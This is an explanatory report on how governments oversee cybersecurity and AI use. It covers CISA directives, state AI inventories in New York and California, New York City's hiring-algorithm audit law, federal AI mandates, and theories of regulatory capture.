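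A system without an authorization may still be secure, because the paperwork may just be late. The smart cards matter more, because a stolen password is much less useful to a hacker who also needs the card. The inspector general had reported both problems months before OPM found the hackers, but could only make recommendations. OMB received OPM's report along with every other agency's. OPM's director was best placed to shut the systems down, but the agency depended on them.

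In June 2015, after the breach, the federal CIO gave agencies 30 days to tighten their security. By the end of July, 72 percent of civilian agencies' users were logging in with a smart card or a similarly strong method, up from 42 percent. Agencies had had four years to carry out the smart card order, but they did a large part of the work in a few weeks once the White House was tracking their progress.

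### Binding directives

The 2014 law also let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory orders to civilian agencies about particular security problems. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, took over this work after Congress created it in 2018.

The first directive, in May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix any critical flaw the department found in their internet-facing systems. Department staff scanned those systems, reported the flaws to each agency, and scanned again to check whether they had been fixed. GAO reviewed the directives in 2020 and found that compliance with this one had reached 87 percent by 2017. Over four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws on time. They did worse toward the end of that period, which officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown.

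The department issued this directive about two weeks before OPM announced its breach, so some of the improvement was probably a reaction to the breach. Under a later directive, issued in November 2021, CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using and gave agencies a deadline to fix each one, usually two weeks for recent flaws. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems that faced the internet. Agencies might have hurried to fix these flaws anyway, since attackers were already using them. But Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security, found in 2024 that federal agencies were more likely to meet CISA's deadlines than organizations that didn't have to.

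| Order | What agencies had to do | Deadline | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FISMA's general duties** | Protect each system in proportion to the risk | A report every year | The inspector general, who could only recommend changes |
| **Smart card order** (2011) | Require smart cards for access to systems | From late 2011 | OMB, mostly from the agencies' own reports |
| **Critical flaws directive** (2015) | Fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems | 30 days | Department staff, by scanning the systems |
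| **Known exploited flaws directive** (2021) | Fix the flaws on CISA's list | Usually two weeks for recent flaws | CISA, partly through automated monitoring of agencies' networks |

The directives gave agencies a specific task and a deadline, and someone outside the agency checked the result. An agency has little room to dispute whether it has installed a software update. CISA has no power to fine a late agency, so fear of penalties doesn't explain the difference.

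The outside check was probably the most important of these features. The smart card order also had a clear task and a starting date, but agencies neglected it until the White House began to publish results. GAO also found that the department didn't consistently verify agencies' own reports that they had completed a directive, and it recommended a strategy for doing so. This evidence doesn't show that the directives prevented breaches, since an agency could fix everything on CISA's list and still be breached through a careless contractor.

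### How state security chiefs see it

States have also moved toward central control of cybersecurity. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* surveyed the chief information security officers of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. About 65 percent had a centralized cybersecurity function, and 73 percent said a centralized model would most benefit their state, up from 60 percent in 2024.

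The same survey found that only 22 percent of the security chiefs were extremely or very confident that their state's information was safe from cyberthreats, down from 48 percent in 2022. This drop is weak evidence against central control, because the chiefs' authority hardly changed over the same period. In each of the last three surveys, just over three-quarters of them oversaw security for the executive branch.

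Attackers now use AI, and 16 percent of the chiefs reported budget cuts, up from none in 2024. The share of chiefs with little or no confidence in local governments and public universities, which most chiefs don't control, rose from 35 to 63 percent.

Confidence is also a poor measure of security, since a less confident security chief may know more about the attacks. A better test would compare how quickly centralized and decentralized states fix the same flaws. CISA's scans allow such comparisons among federal agencies. The security chiefs' preference for a centralized model also deserves some caution, because that model would give their offices more power.

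### What auditors found in New York

New York's elected State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit in April 2025 that tested central direction of AI at four state agencies: the Department of Motor Vehicles, the Department of Transportation, the prison system and the Office for the Aging. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024.

The state's central IT office, the Office of Information Technology Services (ITS), already had an eight-page AI policy that referred agencies to federal policies for more information, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. Only two sentences of the policy dealt with bias, and ITS kept no inventory of the state's AI. DiNapoli called the audit "a wake-up call", according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025).

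None of the four agencies had its own procedures for approving AI or making sure its data were reliable, and none had periodically reviewed its systems for accuracy and bias. The prison system used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls, but its contract with the vendor didn't address the risk that biased software could lead to unnecessary investigations of inmates.

The DMV used facial recognition to catch fraudulent license applications. Its case was different because ITS, the central office, had determined that the AI policy covered the software, but the department exempted it anyway. The auditors recommended that the two offices review the system together.

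ITS updated its policy in response to the audit and hired the state's first chief AI officer at about the same time. It then asked agencies to report any AI that could directly affect the public. The results, published in December 2025, listed 19 programs at 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). ITS said it hadn't independently validated the entries. The DMV listed tools for verifying documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition system it had used since 2010.

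The inventory also omitted other well-known systems. The state's homeland security department reported Dataminr, a service that scans for threats, but the State Police, who also use it, don't appear in the inventory. At least seven county social services departments had chatbots that the list left out. Some agencies may have reported systems that the state then withheld, which the rules allow for privacy or safety reasons. ITS didn't tell New York Focus how many agencies had submitted anything.

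ITS director Dru Rai told a budget hearing in February 2026 that he would guess the list was "smaller than it should be". At the same hearing, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez asked how his office was handling the risks of Eightfold, a job-matching platform the Labor Department uses that faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. Rai answered, "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk." An agency's own official also accepts the risk under FISMA, but an inspector general checks the agency's work each year.

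In June 2026 ITS updated its guidelines to have agencies assess the risks of their AI tools largely on their own. It dropped a provision that had required certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to do the assessments jointly with ITS. A spokesperson said the office had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reports. The next inventory, due on December 30, 2026, will show whether a lack of training was the problem.

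In 2023 DiNapoli's office reported on AI at New York City agencies, including the police, schools, child welfare and buildings departments, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". It made three recommendations to the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, including a unified framework for AI. In August 2026 a follow-up audit found that the technology office had only partially implemented each one, according to Smart Cities Dive.

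New York City has defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. But as of April 2026 its process for assessing risks was still in development, and agencies took part on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city still had no complete AI inventory. Its spokesperson pointed to that year's report on algorithmic tools, which listed a record number, but agencies decide which tools to include.

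The comptroller's auditors check from outside, as CISA's scanners do, but their follow-up came three years later, and the city had few reasons to hurry in between. The City Council has since ordered an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints from the public. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026, and in August it said it had budgeted for six positions.

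### Federal AI mandates

Federal agencies did no better with their first AI orders. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went line by line through two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They found 45 requirements and searched public sources in late 2022 for evidence that officials had met them.

The researchers could verify that fewer than 40 percent of the requirements had been implemented, and their detailed count comes to about 27 percent. Officials had missed another 16 percent. Public evidence didn't show whether the remaining 58 percent had been implemented. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true share could be higher. But several of the requirements were meant to inform the public, and unpublished work doesn't meet those.

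Compliance was no better with a statute than with an executive order. Officials met none of the four requirements in the AI in Government Act that had deadlines, and central offices were responsible for most of them. OMB was supposed to issue guidance on buying AI and preventing discrimination by October 2021. Agencies then had to post plans for following the guidance, which they couldn't do until it existed. OPM was supposed to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. OMB was also about 16 months late in publishing its advice on regulating AI under the 2019 order.

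Under that advice, domain regulators were asked to publish plans describing their legal powers over AI, the information they collected from industry and any rules they were considering. Of the 41 agencies that the researchers thought the order covered, five had published a plan by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Transportation, which includes the regulators of aircraft and car safety, did not publish a plan.

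The 2020 order also required most agencies to publish inventories of their AI. The researchers checked only the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had confirmed were using AI, so as not to fault agencies with nothing to report, and found that 23 had published no inventory. Even a published inventory could leave out a prominent system. Customs and Border Protection had a public website and six published privacy assessments on the facial recognition it used on travelers, but its parent department's inventory didn't include the system.

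Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of staff, expertise and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. Nobody had published a list of the agencies that had to write plans, and the researchers got no answer when they asked. Agencies had to decide for themselves which of their programs counted as AI. They may also have doubted that the 2020 order would last, because President Trump signed it after losing that year's election.

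Outside scrutiny may improve compliance. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight more agencies published an inventory or an explanation. All but one were large agencies covered by a 1990 law that gives OMB more authority over their finances. The researchers suggest this reflects the White House's role in pushing agencies to comply, though large agencies also have more staff.

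### Federal chief AI officers and inventories since 2024

In 2024 OMB told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for complying with its AI rules. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* examined the 42 plans that agencies filed. It found that 88 percent mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 33 percent specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and 21 percent explained how those safeguards worked.

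President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, but OMB kept the role of chief AI officer. Its April 2025 memo requires each agency to have one and to manage the risks of high-impact AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21* (2025). New compliance plans were due that September. After the deadline, FedScoop (2025) could find roughly 20 of them.

In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their inventories, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of the growth comes from clearer instructions. Some agencies still lag. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

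The entries for the riskiest uses are often incomplete. Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, which means they have to describe their testing, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked at least some of this information. An agency may have tested a system without filling in the form, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether it did.

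Agencies also have some room to avoid the stricter requirements by deciding that an AI use isn't high-risk. In 2024 those requirements covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but in 2025 they covered AI that served as the "principal basis" for one. Most uses kept their high-risk label under the new wording, but agencies dropped it for 32 of those that Brookings could match between the two years. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, such as software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

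OMB's most forceful AI order resembles a CISA directive. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the required safeguards on their high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, but a handful of departments were still working on them after the deadline, and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that lagged in posting updated inventories. The order had no equivalent of CISA's scans, so a news outlet had to ask the agencies about their progress.

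### Which AI orders can someone check?

A central office can check compliance with some AI orders more easily than others. WaTech's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), from Washington State's central IT office, requires every agency to name an AI contact. The contact should know which AI systems the agency uses but need not be a technical specialist. The central office can quickly find out which agencies haven't named one. The policy also requires agencies to identify and document their AI, which is harder to confirm because the central office may not know about a system an agency leaves out.

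Contract records can help find software missing from an agency's inventory. New York Focus used them to show that the State Police had Dataminr. A central IT office that takes part in purchasing could compare contracts with the inventory every month, send each agency a list of its missing software, and allow 30 days to add each entry or explain the omission. This wouldn't catch tools that staff get for free or build themselves.

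To find out whether New York's prison software flags some inmates' calls unfairly, people who know both prisons and software have to collect a sample of calls, decide what counts as a justified flag and compare the results across groups. A central office can't learn this from a scan, but it can order the agency to run the test by a certain date and hand over the data.

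## What does each kind of overseer fail to see?

A central office can order an agency to test an AI system only if it knows the agency has one. Domain regulators have the same problem with private firms. In California and New York City, overseers missed systems and violations that outsiders then found, mostly by reading public documents.

### California's empty inventory

In October 2023 Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 302, which requires the California Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The department sends the list to the legislature each year. A separate inventory of generative AI began with Newsom's executive order. The department refused to give that inventory to CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet, calling its release an unnecessary security risk.

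California's *Government Code section 11546.45.5* defines an automated decision system as a process that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. Spam filters, calculators and databases don't count. A system is high-risk if the decision it assists or replaces has "a legal or similarly significant effect", including an effect on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

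An agency that reports a system must describe the decisions the system supports, the alternatives, any research on how well it works, the personal data it uses and the safeguards against error and bias. In its legislative analysis *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the inventory to cover systems that help determine unemployment insurance and length of incarceration.

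For the first inventory of high-risk systems, the California Department of Technology emailed instructions to officials at 204 state bodies and sent weekly reminders. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

CalMatters quickly pointed to two likely omissions. The prison system gave most inmates a score from COMPAS, a program that critics have accused of racial bias. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. Over the 2020 holidays, the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people after using the scores, and the state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

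Jonathan Porat, the Department of Technology's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. His office couldn't tell even from a contract whether an agency was using the software.

The law's wording may have made it easier for agencies to answer no. Unemployment benefits aren't among the six areas it names. The word "including" makes those areas only examples, and losing an income at Christmas is surely a significant effect, but an official could have read the list as complete. Officials may also have thought COMPAS wasn't covered because prison staff use its scores alongside their own judgment. The law covers tools that only assist a decision, but nobody outside the agency was checking how officials read the definition.

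Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research technology and civil rights, requested the records behind the first inventory. They received a single spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, as they described in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026).

Agencies also had little reason to report a system, because they then had to describe and defend it in a report to legislators, while answering no required nothing further. The law sets no penalty for a wrong answer. The Employment Development Department also told CalMatters that it kept its fraud detection confidential to avoid helping criminals.

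Legislative staff seem to have expected a different result from the first inventory. In the year before it became public, they estimated that assessing the algorithms state agencies use for consequential decisions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat couldn't fully explain the mismatch, but he suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems.

### The second inventory

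The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), surveyed 182 agencies and listed six high-risk systems in use.

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | Prison system | Scores inmates' needs, such as drug treatment, to guide their rehabilitation plans |
| **California Static Risk Assessment** | Prison system | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release |
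| **Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System** | Prison system | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end a person's parole |
| **Proctorio** | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| **Turnitin AI Writing Detection Tool** | California State University | Estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
| **Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect** | Employment Development Department | Rates the fraud risk of unemployment claims |

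The department also listed a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and a discontinued university experiment with a chatbot that reviewed job applications.

Some of these systems weren't new. The prison system had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. The state was therefore using one of the country's best-known risk-scoring programs when the legislature received a report of zero high-risk systems.

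The entries contain the sort of detail legislators had asked for. People with the highest score on the static risk assessment can't join certain programs that let inmates finish their sentences in the community. If the score is automated, the prison system can't change it, so a person who wants to appeal must go to the county that reported the criminal record. The university acknowledged that, in outside studies, AI-writing detectors wrongly flagged students, especially non-native English speakers. But the entry for the fraud software doesn't mention the 2020 pause.

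The department credited the longer list to a more thorough evaluation, which included meetings with agencies about their systems. But it held those meetings with agencies that had reported something, six of which then withdrew seven systems. Such meetings can catch a system that doesn't belong on the list, but they are much less likely to catch one that an agency left out. Agencies could add systems after the deadline, but the department described no similar check on the roughly 165 agencies that never reported any.

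Most of the withdrawals look right. One system watched for cyberattacks, and another managed security cameras whose automated features were switched off. A harder case was the Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", which the agency removed in part because, it said, the system was only a compilation of data. The law exempts compilations of data but covers data analytics, so the label alone doesn't settle whether the law covers the system. The Department of Technology accepted the agency's explanation, which was one short paragraph.

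Copeland and Glaberson named two systems still missing from the list. One is an assessment that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the health risks of patients on Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program. They argue that inventories do more harm than good, because keeping one means accepting that agencies will use such systems and building a bureaucracy around them. An inventory alone doesn't protect anyone, but legislators would struggle to restrict systems they didn't know about.

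### What a CIO can't reach

The inventory would have gaps even if every agency answered honestly and completely, because the law excludes the University of California, the legislature, the courts and most boards. It also doesn't cover cities, counties or school districts, although some police forces and teachers use AI. San Jose and San Francisco have published their own inventories.

The boundaries can seem odd to the people they affect. California State University had to report its exam-monitoring software, but the University of California wouldn't have to report the same product. If a county jail scored its inmates, the state inventory wouldn't include the scores.

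The inventory's largest omission is private firms. An unemployed Californian can look up the software that scores benefit claims, but not the software that employers use to reject their job applications. New York City tried to regulate hiring software directly.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer or employment agency can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

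The auditor must calculate an impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors compare groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though other discrimination laws would apply.

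The city gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The DCWP acts as a domain regulator for hiring software but lacks a domain regulator's usual knowledge of the field. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the council that the department wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

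The DCWP also narrowed the law when it wrote the rules. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the DCWP's rule, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each, therefore needs a bias audit, while an employer that uses the same tool on every candidate but weighs the three factors equally does not.

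A lawyer quoted in Ion Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* said that several of his employer clients put their audits aside after the final rule came out in April 2023, because people were substantially involved in their decisions.

Soon after enforcement began in July 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, had no such tool, or decided that the rule didn't cover theirs. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

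The law also gives employers a reason not to publish a poor ratio, because doing so may invite a discrimination lawsuit that would cost far more than the fines. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided not to publish them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 published audits after searching for hundreds of hours over more than a year. They could find audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The DCWP kept no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

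Many audits also lacked data on candidates' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If it also rejected 20 candidates who hadn't given their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.70.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement during the law's first two years. His office has also audited state and city agencies' own use of AI.

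The DCWP reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and how companies posted the results. Some might not hold up under a full investigation, but even if only half did, the DCWP would have missed most of those.

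DLA Piper reports that the DCWP hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's central IT office, the Office of Technology and Innovation, about possible violations. That office had advised on the rules, so the DCWP could have asked it for technical help.

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. When the auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached the DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

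A better helpline would solve only part of this problem. Unless the employer tells them, most candidates don't learn that software scored them. An employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply won't send the notice, so its candidates don't know they have anything to complain about.

The review of 32 companies also can't show how many employers failed to publish an audit, because the DCWP checked companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as having published one. California's Department of Technology similarly interviewed the agencies that had reported systems.

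Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the DCWP accepted ten of the state audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and to ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. An office that mostly waits for complaints would have little evidence of whether noncompliance was widespread.

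*Null Compliance* describes the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) as having no power to investigate on its own initiative, but DiNapoli's auditors concluded that it could. The department has done so in other areas. In February 2026 it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them, according to its *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers, Continues "Fee Free February"* (2026). The DCWP knew where to send the notices because those agencies were registered, but it has no such list of employers that use hiring software.

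The DCWP may now be more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Levine can subpoena companies, which would help him find out how much weight an employer gives a score. But under the rule's definition, an employer can still avoid an audit by giving the software slightly less weight.

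Since January 2026, Illinois has instead banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A ban on discrimination is harder to avoid by changing the weights, but someone still has to find out that a tool discriminates.

### Harms that fall between fields

Hiring at least has a law and an agency to enforce it. Some harms span several fields but don't clearly belong to any, as water utilities' weak cybersecurity did for years. A general chatbot can cause such harms because people ask it about many subjects.

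Suppose a woman who has just lost her job asks a chatbot whether she can halve her blood pressure pills to save money, whether she can leave her apartment before the lease ends, and whether she should cash in her retirement savings. If a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser gave her a bad answer, she could complain to the body that licensed them, but the chatbot has no license in any of these fields.

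It is unclear whether a company practices medicine when its software answers a question about pills, and chatbot companies tend to warn users that the answers aren't professional advice. The insurance commissioner usually regulates software through the licensed firm that uses it, but can't do so here because the woman is using the chatbot herself. A hospital that gave the same chatbot to patients would be easier to hold responsible.

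Even a regulator that decided to act would see only part of the problem. If the medical board, the state bar and the securities regulator each received ten complaints about the chatbot, each might consider them minor. Together, the 30 complaints might show that the chatbot often gives confident answers without asking which state the user lives in or what other medicines she takes, but the three offices would normally have no reason to share them.

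Nor would a central IT office see these conversations, because the woman isn't a state agency.

New laws often follow the same boundaries between fields. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) found that proposed AI laws around the country mostly address specific uses and industries. For example, a state might ban chatbots from posing as therapists but not address the question about the lease.

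Cross-sector enforcers are better placed to deal with a product like this, because consumer law applies to the sale, whatever the conversation is about. But a wrong answer isn't necessarily deceptive, especially if the company warned users about mistakes. According to WilmerHale, the DCWP can challenge a practice as unconscionable (grossly unfair) only after it completes a lengthy rulemaking. A bill introduced in November 2026 would let it act faster. The department has also proposed a rule on AI chatbots, but its recent work in this area seems to concern customer service more than medical or legal advice.

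### Checking the people who answer "no"

The failures in Sacramento and New York City had similar causes, even though one overseer dealt with state agencies and the other with private employers.

| | California's inventory | New York City's hiring law |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides whether a tool counts** | The agency that uses it | The employer that uses it |
| **What prompts a closer look** | The agency reports a system | Someone complains, or the employer publishes an audit |
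| **Penalty for wrongly leaving a tool out** | None | Up to $1,500 a day, if the DCWP finds out |
| **Who noticed the gaps** | Journalists and researchers | State auditors and researchers |

California's law covers any tool that assists a decision, a broader definition than New York City's, but agencies still reported nothing. New York City's fines have little effect on employers that don't expect anyone to check. A clearer definition and a real penalty would help in both places, but neither would be enough unless someone checks claims that the law doesn't apply.

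One inexpensive way to do this is to examine a random sample of the "no" answers. If eight of the 165 or so California agencies that answered "no" had left out a high-risk system, a thorough check of 40 picked at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight. The sample would also give legislators an estimate of how many systems the inventory misses. The DCWP could do the same with large employers and subpoena any that refused to answer.

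Overseers could also ask for a short written reason with each "no". California already has these from the agencies that withdrew a system, so outsiders can question the one the Department of Rehabilitation gave. Employers in New York City could file a similar statement that they use scoring software but don't give it enough weight to need an audit, since a false statement is easier to punish than silence.

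Vendors are another source because they know their customers. A state could require companies that sell scoring software to its agencies to give the central IT office a list of those customers. This would be harder for New York City because many vendors are based elsewhere and the hiring law places its duties on employers. A state legislature has more room to require such lists from companies that sell to local employers. The lists would show who bought the software, but the overseer would still have to ask how the buyers use it.

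Overseers should publish the answers, including the negative ones, in one place. Outsiders did much of the work of finding errors in both cities, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of bias audits so that researchers don't have to search thousands of websites.

Random checks and vendor lists wouldn't help the woman with the pills and the lease, because no agency or employer chose the chatbot for her. Regulators would learn more from a shared record of complaints, sorted by product as well as by field. The medical board, the state bar and the securities regulator could then see that the ten complaints each had received were about the same chatbot.

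## Which kind of overseer is easier to capture?

An overseer that finds a faulty AI system also has to be willing to act on it, and a captured overseer may hold back to protect the firms or agencies it oversees. Capture rarely requires bribery. It can come from habit, dependence or career plans, and the officials involved may sincerely believe they are doing their jobs well.

Researchers have studied capture for more than 50 years, mostly in fields such as trucking, banking and insurance. There is almost no direct evidence on capture in AI oversight, so any comparison of central IT offices and domain regulators has to rely on evidence from those fields and on how each kind of overseer works.

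### How industries win over regulators

The economist George Stigler wrote the best-known account of capture in 1971, when many economists assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, explain his argument that industries often want regulation because a government can keep out their competitors, hold back rival products, fix prices and pay subsidies.

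Industries tend to get the rules they want because each firm has more at stake than each customer. Suppose that each year a rule costs a million customers $5 each and gives five firms an extra $1 million each. Any of the firms would pay a lobbyist to defend the rule, but few customers would spend a day fighting it to save $5.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that in the 1930s states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railroads hauled freight over shorter distances, and so competed more with trucks. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Moreover, soon after he wrote, Congress deregulated airlines and trucking, and industries lost many fights against new environmental rules. Moss and Carpenter describe capture as "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional" in a 2014 book on preventing it.

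A rule that suits an industry doesn't prove that the industry captured the regulator. Employers benefited from New York City's narrow definition of hiring software, but the city's consumer department may have wanted a narrow rule because it had no new money to enforce the law.

Industries can also influence what a regulator knows. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed theories of this kind of lobbying, along with others about career moves and threats. According to Baker (2013), in *Antitrust Enforcement And Sectoral Regulation*, his main lesson is that capture is possible because firms have information that the public and its representatives struggle to get. This is a serious problem with AI because an examiner can demand an insurer's records on a pricing model, but only the vendor may know about a bad test result that it never shared with the insurer.

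It can be hard to tell whether a regulator has been captured by the companies it oversees or has learned from them. When the TSA rewrote its pipeline order after operators complained, it may have been giving in to them or correcting a mistake.

The best evidence on career moves comes from insurance, where regulators have begun to oversee AI. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) found that 38 percent of state insurance commissioners worked in the industry after their term, and that these commissioners were more lenient when they checked insurers' finances. Insurers in their states overstated their capital by up to 10 percent during the 2008 financial crisis. InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* found that 24 of the 50 commissioners in office a decade ago went directly into the industry.

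These commissioners may not have gone easy on insurers to earn a job, since people who think insurers need little supervision may be more likely both to regulate gently and to enjoy working for them. Baker, who worked at two federal regulators, thinks that firms hire former officials mostly for their expertise and that the prospect of a later job in industry helps agencies recruit. The bank examiner study also found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired. An agency that needs AI specialists could lose many candidates if it barred them from joining AI companies later.

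Nobody seems to have checked whether insurance commissioners who later join the industry also go easier on insurers' AI. The NAIC's pilot of its AI evaluation tool could help answer this, but states keep the insurers' responses confidential. There also doesn't seem to be a comparable count of the jobs state CIOs take after they leave.

Some regulators depend on industry fees, which are another suspected cause of capture. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, critics said fees had made the offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, too friendly to oil companies. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, point out that the fees came from leases that weren't producing oil or gas, so the agency would have collected more by refusing permission to drill. They found little systematic evidence that fees cause capture.

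### Does it help to split the power?

A legislature can make capture harder by requiring a firm to win over more than one regulator. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses a mathematical model to show that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can protect the public.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor's claims-screening software has two hidden flaws. It rejects too many valid claims and has a security hole. A report of either flaw would stop a sale worth $1 million to the vendor. An examiner who keeps quiet risks his career, so he wouldn't do it for less than $600,000, perhaps in the form of a well-paid job later.

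| Who checks the software | Cost of the examiners' silence | Vendor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| **One examiner** looks for both flaws | $600,000 | Gains $400,000 |
| **Two examiners** look for one flaw each | $1.2 million | Loses $200,000 |
| **Two examiners**, one of whom is close to the industry and would accept $300,000 | $900,000 | Gains $100,000 |
| **Either examiner**, because the vendor needs only one approval and can pick the cheaper examiner | $300,000 | Gains $700,000 |

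Splitting the work stops the deal in the second row because either examiner can block the sale and both are expensive to capture. A vendor with $5 million at stake could still afford to pay both. If the vendor can choose its examiner, as in the last row, adding a second one makes capture cheaper. Splitting could also backfire if neither examiner saw enough of the evidence to recognize a flaw.

In Laffont and Martimort's more general model, regulators propose the corrupt deals themselves, and splitting oversight between regulators helps prevent capture when they propose deals that any kind of firm would accept. Real regulators rarely make explicit offers, so the model is more useful for understanding incentives than for predicting behavior.

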